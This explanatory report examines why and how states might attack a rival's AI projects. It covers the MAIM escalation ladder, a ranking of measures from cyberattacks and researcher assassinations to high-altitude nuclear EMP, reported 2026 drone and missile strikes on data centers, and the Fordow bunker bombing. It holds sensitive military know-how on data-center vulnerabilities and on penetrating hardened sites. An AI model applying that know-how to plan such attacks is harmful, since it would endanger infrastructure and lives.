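# Conventional strikes, cyber sabotage and nuclear weapons as means of attacking AI infrastructure

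## Why would a state attack a rival's AI project, and what means could it choose from?

A state might attack a rival's AI infrastructure to stop or slow the rival's work on advanced AI. Its targets could be the computers, buildings, power supplies or people behind that work. Analysts who discuss such attacks usually have in mind the United States and China, and the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. An attacker could use conventional precision strikes, using non-nuclear missiles, bombs or drones guided to a chosen target. It could use cyber sabotage, breaking into computer systems to damage or halt a project rather than just spy on it. Or it could use nuclear weapons, either against particular sites or high above the ground, where an explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that can damage power grids and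 electronics over a wide area. The case for using nuclear weapons depends on what they would achieve that the other two means would not. That depends on what the attacker fears and how long a delay would be enough to relieve that fear.

### What the attacker would fear

Most versions of the fear start from AI that does AI research. Once AI systems can design their own successors without human help, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival can catch up. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this process an intelligence recursion and distinguishes it from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons faster than rivals could counter them, and perhaps to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Strategists call this position a decisive strategic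 advantage, meaning that the holder gets its way in every domain and nobody can dislodge it.

A second fear is that the rival might lose control of the AI it builds. This could happen even if the rival is not hostile, so assurances about its good intentions would not help. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a loss of control would endanger even the rival's allies.

The first fear is hard to relieve with assurances. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) looked at how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to destroy other countries' independence, and found two obstacles. First, a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise with few consequences, because it would no longer depend on other countries' opinion of it. Second, its intentions could change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones. Patell and Guest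 still think that restraint could do some good. A real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether it would use it to crush anyone. These doubts mean the adversary would need less reassurance to stay below the threshold of war.

Those doubts are reasonable. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest note that this would require many technical conditions to hold at once. Jacob Stokes raises a more general doubt in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argues that a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or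 influence, and might fail. But states act on what they believe, so a government could start a war over an advantage that was never attainable.

Researchers disagree about whether a state would attack a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have started preventive wars before when they expected a rival to gain a decisive lead. They also give reasons for doubt in this case: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not work, and it is hard to picture either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a smaller shift in its position than superintelligence might cause. They think an attack would be most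 likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at speed. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) rate preventive war over AGI as unlikely in absolute terms, whether a state fights to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival.

### The MAIM argument and its ladder

The best-known argument for expecting such attacks comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has a strong motive to stop a rival from building a superintelligence that would threaten the state's survival, and that it also has the means, because AI projects are much easier to damage than to defend.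 The paper concludes that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and that a government that expects sabotage has less reason to make one. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and presents it both as a description of where the great powers already stand and as a regime worth stabilizing.

The paper's escalation ladder has five rungs. The first is espionage, which gives a state the knowledge it needs for any further step. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a model's training so that it performs poorly. If that is not enough, the state moves to overt cyberattacks to disrupt the project. The fourth rung is kinetic (physical) attacks on data centers. The fifth is broader hostilities, in which the state climbs older ladders of military escalation or threatens assets unrelated to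 AI. Between nuclear powers, those older ladders end in nuclear war, but the paper has no separate rung for nuclear strikes on AI sites. It calls even conventional kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary".

That remark holds only while cyberattacks and other sabotage work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a case in which AI projects become very resistant to both. Deterrence would then depend on the threat to fire missiles at data centers, and so on a readiness to risk nuclear escalation. Better cybersecurity could therefore push a frightened state toward missile strikes.

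MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas its Cold War model, mutual assured destruction, deters a first strike by threatening to destroy the attacker afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. The attacker acts before the dangerous AI exists, based on its own judgment of how close the rival is to building it. Critics have focused most on this judgment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the three authors underrate how hard it is to see a rival's progress. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. They concede that bad information could set off an early or mistaken attack, but argue that the race to superintelligence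 creates this risk with or without MAIM.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop its AI program. The state loses the program whether it gives it up or races on and is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state bent on racing. That state must spend heavily on protection, which takes resources from research, and by refusing to negotiate under mounting pressure, it reveals its intentions to everyone. The reply is fair as far as delay goes, but it does not show that the state would stop. If the state kept going, an attacker would start considering stronger weapons.

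### Delaney's ranking of the measures

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) extended the ladder upwards. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, imagines China as the attacker and the United States as the leader, for simplicity, and lists six measures in ascending order of severity:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. physical sabotage of data centers that nobody can trace to its sponsor
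3. repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose EMP would destroy electronics of every kind across the continental United States

Delaney judges that the likelihood of China choosing a measure falls "greatly from top to bottom" of the list. He expects an attacker to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, because these leave time to negotiate before a full war begins. He still uses the two nuclear entries to answer the objection that the United States might carry on in hardened or scattered facilities. He argues that a few high-altitude explosions could set AI development back by years.

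Delaney also puts numbers on the MAIM argument, which few others have done. He estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Given that, he estimates a chance of about 60 percent that China acts and delays American AI by at least six months. Given both, he estimates a chance of about 60 percent that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The first two alone give a 42 percent chance of damaging attacks of some kind, which seems much higher than Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. Much of the difference may be in what they count, since a successful campaign of cyberattacks satisfies Delaney's premise but few people would call it a preventive war. Delaney places the nuclear measures at the bottom of the list but gives no separate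 figure for them, so their likelihood can't be worked out from the 42 percent.

American policy analysts have begun to discuss the middle of this range openly. Stokes's CNAS report recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how to halt a Chinese AGI project. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), published in the magazine Futurism, presented this as a call to consider strikes on Chinese data centers, a stronger reading than the report's own summary suggests. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, published on the French technology site Developpez.com, listed conventional bombing and preventive cyberattacks as the measures under discussion, and quoted Stokes as calling this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

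### What a data center contains, and what lies elsewhere

A frontier data center is one of the largest computing sites, where companies train and run their most capable models. It holds AI chips, specialized processors that work in clusters of many thousands and whose combined processing power the industry calls compute. The chips sit in racks inside very large, mostly low buildings, and fast cables connect them so that they can work on one model together. They turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so each site needs a cooling system that runs whenever the chips do. A modest staff of technicians, engineers and guards runs the site. The researchers who design the models mostly work in offices elsewhere.

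Electricity largely determines where such sites go. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes demand that often reaches gigawatts, the output of a large power station, and high-capacity grid connections that can take years to secure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay in starting up would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. That figure is the owner's loss, and a government that believed it was in a race for survival would value the same year quite differently.

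AI data centers are hard to hide because of their size and heat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, for the same reasons, it is hard to put them underground, out of reach of ordinary bombs, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the new AI "megacampuses" to become high-value strategic targets. The attacks on data centers in 2026 have made that forecast less hypothetical.

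But destroying one of these sites would not destroy the AI project. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that a company can copy and keep at other sites. The know-how is in researchers' heads and in their code and notes. New chips may come from factories in a third country, and a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this supply chain so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years, which would hurt a project without an attack on any data center.

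These parts depend on one another. Model weights are of little use without chips to run them, and Delaney doubts that China could compete with its smaller stock of compute even if it had the same models as the United States. Losing a large site would therefore set a project back, though the damage may lessen over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and methods for training across scattered machines will together eventually allow developers to advance beyond the current frontier without a large data center, which is the most conspicuous target in an AI project.

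### Delay, denial and the price of a bigger weapon

A state attacking a rival's AI project could aim to delay it or to deny it success permanently. Which of these it can hope to achieve depends on what survives the attack. Destroying chips and buildings delays the project until they are replaced, which would take years at most, according to published modelling. Denial would require the attacker to prevent reconstruction indefinitely or get the other government to give up.

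Supporters of MAIM have a more modest goal than denial. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that each can verify. Delaney's standard, a delay of six months, is lower still. A two-year delay might satisfy a state that expected to catch up within that time, but it would be much less useful to a state that expected the first superintelligence to settle world politics for good, whenever it came.

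Once the attacker has fixed on an aim, a little arithmetic shows what a nuclear weapon would have to offer. Let *p* be the chance that an attack achieves the aim, *B* the value of the aim to the attacker, and *C* the cost of the means, including the retaliation it should expect. An attack is then worth *p* × *B* − *C*. Nuclear weapons are worth choosing over conventional ones only if

(*p* nuclear − *p* conventional) × *B* > *C* nuclear − *C* conventional.

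Suppose that *B* is 100 and *p* nuclear is 0.95. If conventional weapons have a 0.90 chance of success, using nuclear weapons instead adds 0.05 × 100, or 5. If they have only a 0.20 chance, it adds 75. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the first case, nuclear use would make sense only if the state expected the consequences to be barely worse than those of a conventional strike. In the second, it could accept much more retaliation.

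The left-hand side depends on the gap between the two chances, so the failure of conventional weapons is not enough to justify nuclear ones. Suppose the aim is denial, and copied weights and surviving researchers would let the rival rebuild after either kind of attack. Then *p* conventional might be 0.20 and *p* nuclear only 0.25, which brings the gain back down to 5. The gain also cannot exceed *B*, the whole value of the aim, so a state that puts the extra cost of nuclear use above *B* should refuse it even if nothing else would work.

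Fear raises *B*. A government convinced that its survival is at stake might put *B* at 1,000, and then the same small gap of 0.05 is worth 50. Patell and Guest's warning that an adversary could consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking follows the same arithmetic. The difference on the right is also smaller than it first looks, because a conventional attack on another great power's territory is already very dangerous, which raises *C* conventional. Delaney notes, for example, that the United States might mistake China's long-range conventional missiles for nuclear ones.

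The inequality compares only two ways of attacking, and even the better one might be worse than not attacking. A state could instead leave the rival alone and prepare for the consequences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do something like this by making its own AI sector resilient, developing counters to new weapons, and not trying to change the pace of progress.

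A state could steal its rival's model. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to do this in case China reaches AGI first, and Delaney thinks China may hold off from attacking because it expects to follow closely behind, using stolen weights if necessary. Theft leaves the rival's project running but shrinks the lead that made it frightening. The thief may also face only light penalties. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an American research agenda, calls the lack of a strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states a significant gap, and it suggests responses on the scale of economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

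A state could also negotiate instead of attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats to attack, and the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. Such a deal could achieve the delay an attacker wants, provided each side could check that the other was complying.

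## How easily do conventional weapons disable a data center?

Conventional weapons can disable an ordinary data center fairly easily, as several countries showed in 2026. Hackers had attacked data centers for decades, but CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes physical attacks on them as new that year. Between March and October, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine each struck at least one. Some sites were out of action for months, and some of their data was permanently lost. It is less clear whether the same weapons could stop an AI project, because most of the targets were cloud sites, which store data and run software for paying customers.

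### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so that one can fail without stopping the others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack took down two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

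Reports disagree about what happened in Bahrain that spring. CNN dates the "initial" attack there to 30 April, two months after AWS had reported damage. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, writes that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, also reports a further drone strike that month. These accounts fit together most simply if a near miss damaged one zone on 1 March and a second attack, probably on 30 April, disabled another. CNN seems not to have counted the near miss, since it calls the next attack, in July, the second.

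That attack followed the collapse of a ceasefire. On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim could not verify this claim in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). Three days later the Guards said they had destroyed the one Amazon building still left there, according to RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026). If a building was still left, the first claim was probably exaggerated. But CNN reported that satellite images showed extensive damage.

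By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centers in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked. The one the United States attacked was a bank's data center in Tehran, according to Phoenix TV's *美伊战事新变化* (2026). Neither outlet gives the date, weapon or damage of the Tehran attack, so it shows only that the United States was willing to attack a data center.

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore anything held only in one of the three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. Work on the other two UAE zones continued. AWS said the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". Most customers had resumed operations in other regions, it said, by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers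 Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the company was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE. For Bahrain, it promised only another update in early 2027. By then the region will probably have been offline for eight months or more, and AWS has given no date for its return.

### The strikes in Ukraine and Russia

In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and infrastructure of the telecom companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. A strike on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow claimed the data centers were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports this damage but does not specify the weapons or the repair times.

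Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, the company behind Russia's best-known search engine and many of its taxi, payment and cloud services. On the night of 7–8 October, drones started a fire at a Yandex data center in Sasovo, and the company shut the site down. A second strike, on 9 October, damaged its largest data center, in Kaluga. A third, on the night of 10–11 October, shut down its site in Vladimir. Yandex had six data centers in Russia, and the three hit had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes failures in payments, email and diabetics' glucose monitors. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

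The following week Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. By 23 October Ukrainian drones had also struck a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Experts predicted at the time that recovery would take months or years.

Yandex restored access to most data within weeks, though experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that by 10 November engineers had restored access to 97.16 percent of customers' data in Yandex's cloud. The other 2.84 percent, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, had been on badly damaged equipment and belonged to customers with no backups on the platform. Customers who had used the company's backup tools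 lost nothing. By 2 December, eight weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of files on Disk, its file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

Of these attacks, Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex came closest to the core of an AI project. They shut down the buildings that housed the company's three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir, which it uses to train language models. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), an article from T-invariant, quotes specialists who were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity was seriously damaged. They feared that cleaning would take months and that new Nvidia chips would take years to arrive.

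Yandex contradicted the specialists on 26 October. In a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), it said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, where they would resume training models once they were online. Yandex had customers and investors to reassure, so its statement is weaker evidence than an outside inspection. But the specialists were reasoning from how the buildings draw in air, and nothing suggests that they had seen the machines. If Yandex is right, the strikes shut down two AI sites but destroyed none of their supercomputers. The company still lost time, since it was setting the machines up at their new sites more than two weeks after the first strike.

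### How one explosion can stop a whole site

A data center needs continuous power and cooling, so an explosion can stop it without damaging its computers. AWS said the March strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage. The near miss in Bahrain is the clearest example of an outage without a direct hit, because one zone there failed due to a local power problem although no drone had struck the site.

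Much of the equipment that a data center depends on stands outside the server halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), says that losing part of the cooling can take a whole site offline. Smoke can also damage electronics that a fire never reaches. The specialists who worried about Yandex pointed out that soot conducts electricity and can cause short circuits, particularly in halls cooled with outside air. Yandex's supercomputers seem to have escaped this damage, but it could explain how a modest fire ruins expensive chips.

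Shutting down a data center is therefore much easier than destroying what is inside. The strikes of 1 March took down two AWS zones in the UAE. Six months later, AWS had written off the data in one zone that was stored nowhere else, and was still working on the other zone. For an attacker who wants to delay an AI project, destroying the chips probably matters more than destroying the building. If the chips still work, the company can move them to another building with enough power, as Yandex did. Otherwise it has to find new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that the Yandex machines run on American-designed chips that Russia could not easily replace.

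The same article explains why data centers are hard to defend. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, roughly one and a half soccer fields, and those that train frontier models can be far larger. Unlike the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October, a data center and its grid connection cannot be moved. Most data centers stand above ground, and Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA described them to CNN as giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, which owners can do little to harden against bombs and drones.

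Data centers' existing security is designed to keep intruders out rather than to withstand conventional strikes. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) lists the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites.

### Air defense and redundancy

Owners and governments can try to shoot the weapons down. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, has suggested that companies determined to build in the Middle East may need missile defense for their data centers. After the October strikes, Russia's digital development minister said he was working with the Defense Ministry on protection for Yandex's sites. Ukrainian drones had reached three of the company's data centers within four days, even though Russia was in the fifth year of its full-scale war with Ukraine and had long experience of drone attacks.

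Data centers are hard to defend against drones partly because an attacker with cheap drones can afford to keep sending them, and even a good defense will probably let one through eventually. Suppose a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others. Its chance of stopping all of 20 drones is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so at least one gets through 88 percent of the time. A defense with a 99 percent chance of stopping each drone would let at least one through in about 18 percent of such attacks, or 63 percent of the time if the attacker sent 20 drones a night for five nights. These rates are invented, and real interceptions are not independent, since a defender can run out of interceptors or learn from the first wave.

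The value of an imperfect defense depends on how much damage one drone can do. In Bahrain, a single near miss disabled a zone. A large campus with many buildings and several power supplies should lose a smaller share of its capacity to each hit, so an imperfect defense would be worth more there. Electronic jamming can also help, but only against drones that navigate by outside signals.

Redundancy, meaning spare copies and capacity in other places, protected these data centers' users more than air defense did. It protected most of Amazon's customers and every Yandex customer who had kept backups. It worked badly when all the spare capacity was close together. Chan reports that the zones in an AWS region all lie within 100 kilometers of each other, which is far enough apart to withstand a local power cut but close enough for the same enemy to reach them all. Yandex, which had a similar problem,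 advised its cloud customers not to rely solely on switching between parts of its own network and arranged for competitors to host some of them. It has since opened zones at undisclosed locations and made backups the default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

An AI developer would get only part of this benefit. It can keep copies of its model weights at other sites, but keeping spare compute is harder. A second cluster as large as the first would roughly double the cost, and a developer that owned one would be tempted to use it. Justin Copie, the chief executive of the AWS partner company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that few people realize how scarce computing capacity is. A developer that lost its largest site could move the training run elsewhere, but mostly by taking chips away from other work.

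The UAE had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a potential target. The project will now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources. The one-gigawatt first phase is expected to go ahead with some added protection. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They may put some facilities underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge of the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that the details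 were under continuous review.

Spreading the project across more sites would make it harder to stop as a whole, since an attacker would have to succeed at several of them. It would not make any single site much harder to hit, and the UAE would have to divide its interceptors among the sites. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Any delay would be a small success for Iran, even though it is not reported to have hit the campus. Insurance costs could also delay construction. CNN reports that the cost of insuring data centers is rising steeply and that some owners are reconsidering whether to build.

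### From cloud sites to frontier sites

The 2026 attacks are strong evidence that conventional weapons have a good chance of shutting down an exposed data center for weeks or months if the attacker can reach it. For that narrow purpose, *p* conventional in the earlier inequality is already high, so a nuclear weapon would add little. The attacks provide much weaker evidence about what it would take to stop a frontier AI project.

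One reason is size. The three Yandex sites together had little more than a tenth of the capacity planned for the first phase of the UAE campus, and a near miss that disables a small site might take out only one building of a large one. Another reason is distance. Iran attacked neighbors across the Gulf, and Ukraine attacked the western part of neighboring Russia. To reach a frontier site deep inside the United States or China, weapons would have to cross far more territory and get past homeland air defenses.

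None of the attackers said it was trying to stop a rival from building advanced AI. Iran said it hit Amazon because the company works for the American military, and Ukraine said it was answering attacks on its own data centers. A state that did want to stop a rival would probably attack again whenever the rival started to rebuild. The closest example to such a campaign is in Bahrain, where Iran attacked in March, April and July. It is the only place where AWS has written off everything held only in the region.

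The months of disruption in 2026 are also a poor guide to how long a great power's AI project would be delayed. Amazon can serve most of its customers from other countries, so it has little reason to hurry back to Bahrain, especially since Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers would be targets if fighting resumed. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would rebuild faster, but it might struggle to replace its chips, as Russia would have if the Yandex supercomputers had burned.

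The loss of service also did not end AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the October strikes to have a minimal effect on the global AI race, mainly because Russia was already years behind the leaders. Yandex apparently still had all three of its supercomputers at the end of the month, which matters more for Russia's own AI work. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that the machines do not depend on one another. Yandex could therefore put them in different places, and an attacker would have to find each one to destroy them all.

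## Why did Fordow raise the nuclear question, and do AI sites resemble it?

A state that feared attacks on its exposed data centers could put its chips inside a mountain, as Iran did with its uranium centrifuges at Fordow. In June 2025, shortly before the United States bombed the site, American defense officials reportedly heard that perhaps only a nuclear weapon could destroy it. If that were also true of a buried AI site, the gap between *p* nuclear and *p* conventional might be large.

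### The briefing and the strike

Fordow lies inside a mountain near Qom. *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a plant of about 54,000 square feet with some 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The plant was enriching uranium to 60 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. Israeli intelligence estimated that the plant extended as deep as 90 meters underground. Israel had no bomb that could reach that depth and no aircraft that could carry one.

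The United States had both. Its GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator is a 30,000-pound conventional bomb built to burrow into the ground before it explodes, and the B-2 stealth bomber is the only aircraft that carries it in combat. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military had developed the bomb for Fordow. By his account, quoted in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025), an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency began studying the plant in 2009 and worked on it with a colleague for 15 years. They concluded that no existing American weapon could reach the plant, and helped industry design and test one that could.

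The same agency apparently doubted that the new bomb would be enough. *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about 'bunker buster' bomb*, a Guardian article in the Irish Times, cites two defense officials who had heard the agency's assessment. They were told that several GBU-57s would collapse tunnels and bury the plant under rubble but would not reach deep enough to destroy it. According to the assessment, the United States could destroy it completely only by softening the ground with conventional bombs and then dropping a tactical nuclear weapon, a relatively small one intended for a particular military target.

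That option seems not to have gone far. Two people familiar with the deliberations told the Guardian that President Trump was not considering a nuclear weapon, and that Caine and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not brief him on the possibility in their Situation Room meetings. The officials were anonymous, so it is hard to know how firmly the agency held its view. The reported advice was about what it would take to destroy the whole facility, and a government that only wanted to stop enrichment there for a while would not necessarily need a nuclear weapon. Randy Manner, a former deputy director of the agency, thought that conventional bombs might set the program back by six months to a year.

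On 21 June, seven B-2s dropped 14 GBU-57s on Iran, 12 of them on Fordow. The bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 meters and the plant was reportedly at least 80 meters down, so on those figures the bomb should not have reached it. According to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, the Air Force aimed at a ventilation shaft and dropped bombs in succession, so that the later ones fell into the holes made by the earlier ones. The shaft then carried the blast toward the centrifuge hall. The attackers must have known a great deal about the inside of the plant, and may even have had its blueprints.

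### Why the damage estimates differed so much

*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) describes how governments and agencies disagreed about how far the bombing had set back Iran's nuclear program. In an early classified assessment that soon leaked, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the setback at perhaps a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years. Trump said the program had been obliterated. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites for the United Nations, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

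Part of the disagreement was about physical damage. The leaked assessment concluded, with low confidence, that some centrifuges and the lower parts of Fordow had survived. Grossi considered it extremely unlikely that any centrifuges at the bombed sites had survived. He still expected the delay to be short, because Iran had the knowledge and industry to rebuild, and inspectors had lost track of its uranium.

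CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* estimates that Iran might need only one to three months to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb if it could still get at its whole uranium stockpile. If the more enriched part was destroyed or out of reach, it might need at least six to 12 months. Both estimates assume that Iran had thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere.

A nuclear weapon would have left no doubt that Fordow's centrifuge hall was destroyed, but it would not have destroyed centrifuges stored elsewhere or the uranium that American officials believed was mostly at Isfahan. Similarly, an attack on an AI site would not destroy copies of model weights stored elsewhere, and weights are far easier to keep than uranium.

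The strike did not settle the conflict, and the United States and Israel began a new campaign against Iran in February 2026. If Fordow is any guide, an attacker who finds the delay from one conventional strike too short may respond with more conventional strikes.

### Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain

An American submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at the Isfahan complex in central Iran. Some hit the tunnel entrances, but the United States did not try to break into the tunnels themselves. Caine told senators in a classified briefing that the tunnels were probably too deep for the GBU-57 to be effective, according to a CNN report relayed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. American officials believed the tunnels held nearly 60 percent of Iran's enriched uranium.

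The target at Isfahan mattered more than Fordow's centrifuges, and the United States considered its best conventional bomb inadequate against it, but still settled for closing the entrances. Vice President JD Vance said the aim was to bury the material so that Iran could not enrich it further. This is a more modest aim than destruction, and it depends on noticing when Iran starts to dig.

Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers south of the Natanz enrichment plant, may be even harder to destroy than Fordow. Iran announced the project in 2020 as a place to assemble centrifuges, after suspected Israeli sabotage wrecked an above-ground workshop. Some estimates put the halls 80 to 100 meters down, under granite. Analysts infer these figures from the heaps of excavated rock outside, which show how much Iran has dug but not in which direction, so the depth is uncertain.

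CSIS found more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. Iran was hardening the entrances and had apparently moved on from digging to fitting out the interior. Israeli intelligence reportedly believes Iran moved centrifuges there in autumn 2025. The satellite images cannot confirm or refute this, but they suggest the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium.

Trump has threatened to attack Pickaxe Mountain several times. In July, two weeks after the war with Iran had resumed, he said that the United States would be hitting the area "probably pretty soon" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). In September, *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) linked construction at an American test site in New Mexico to preparations for such an attack. By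 early November the United States had still not attacked the mountain. Trump then said that American forces might have to go after it and could finish the job in an hour (Cook, 2026, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*).

CSIS doubts that GBU-57s would destroy the site, and notes that the United States has few of them and is still replacing those it used in 2025. It thinks the Pentagon may prefer to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as at Isfahan. Gulf News' *Verification gaps and hardened sites complicate US response to Iran’s nuclear moves*, drawing on CNN, adds two more non-nuclear options: trying to cut the site off from power, ventilation and transport, and using a deeper-penetrating bomb that the Pentagon is still developing.

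### How a nuclear weapon reaches deeper

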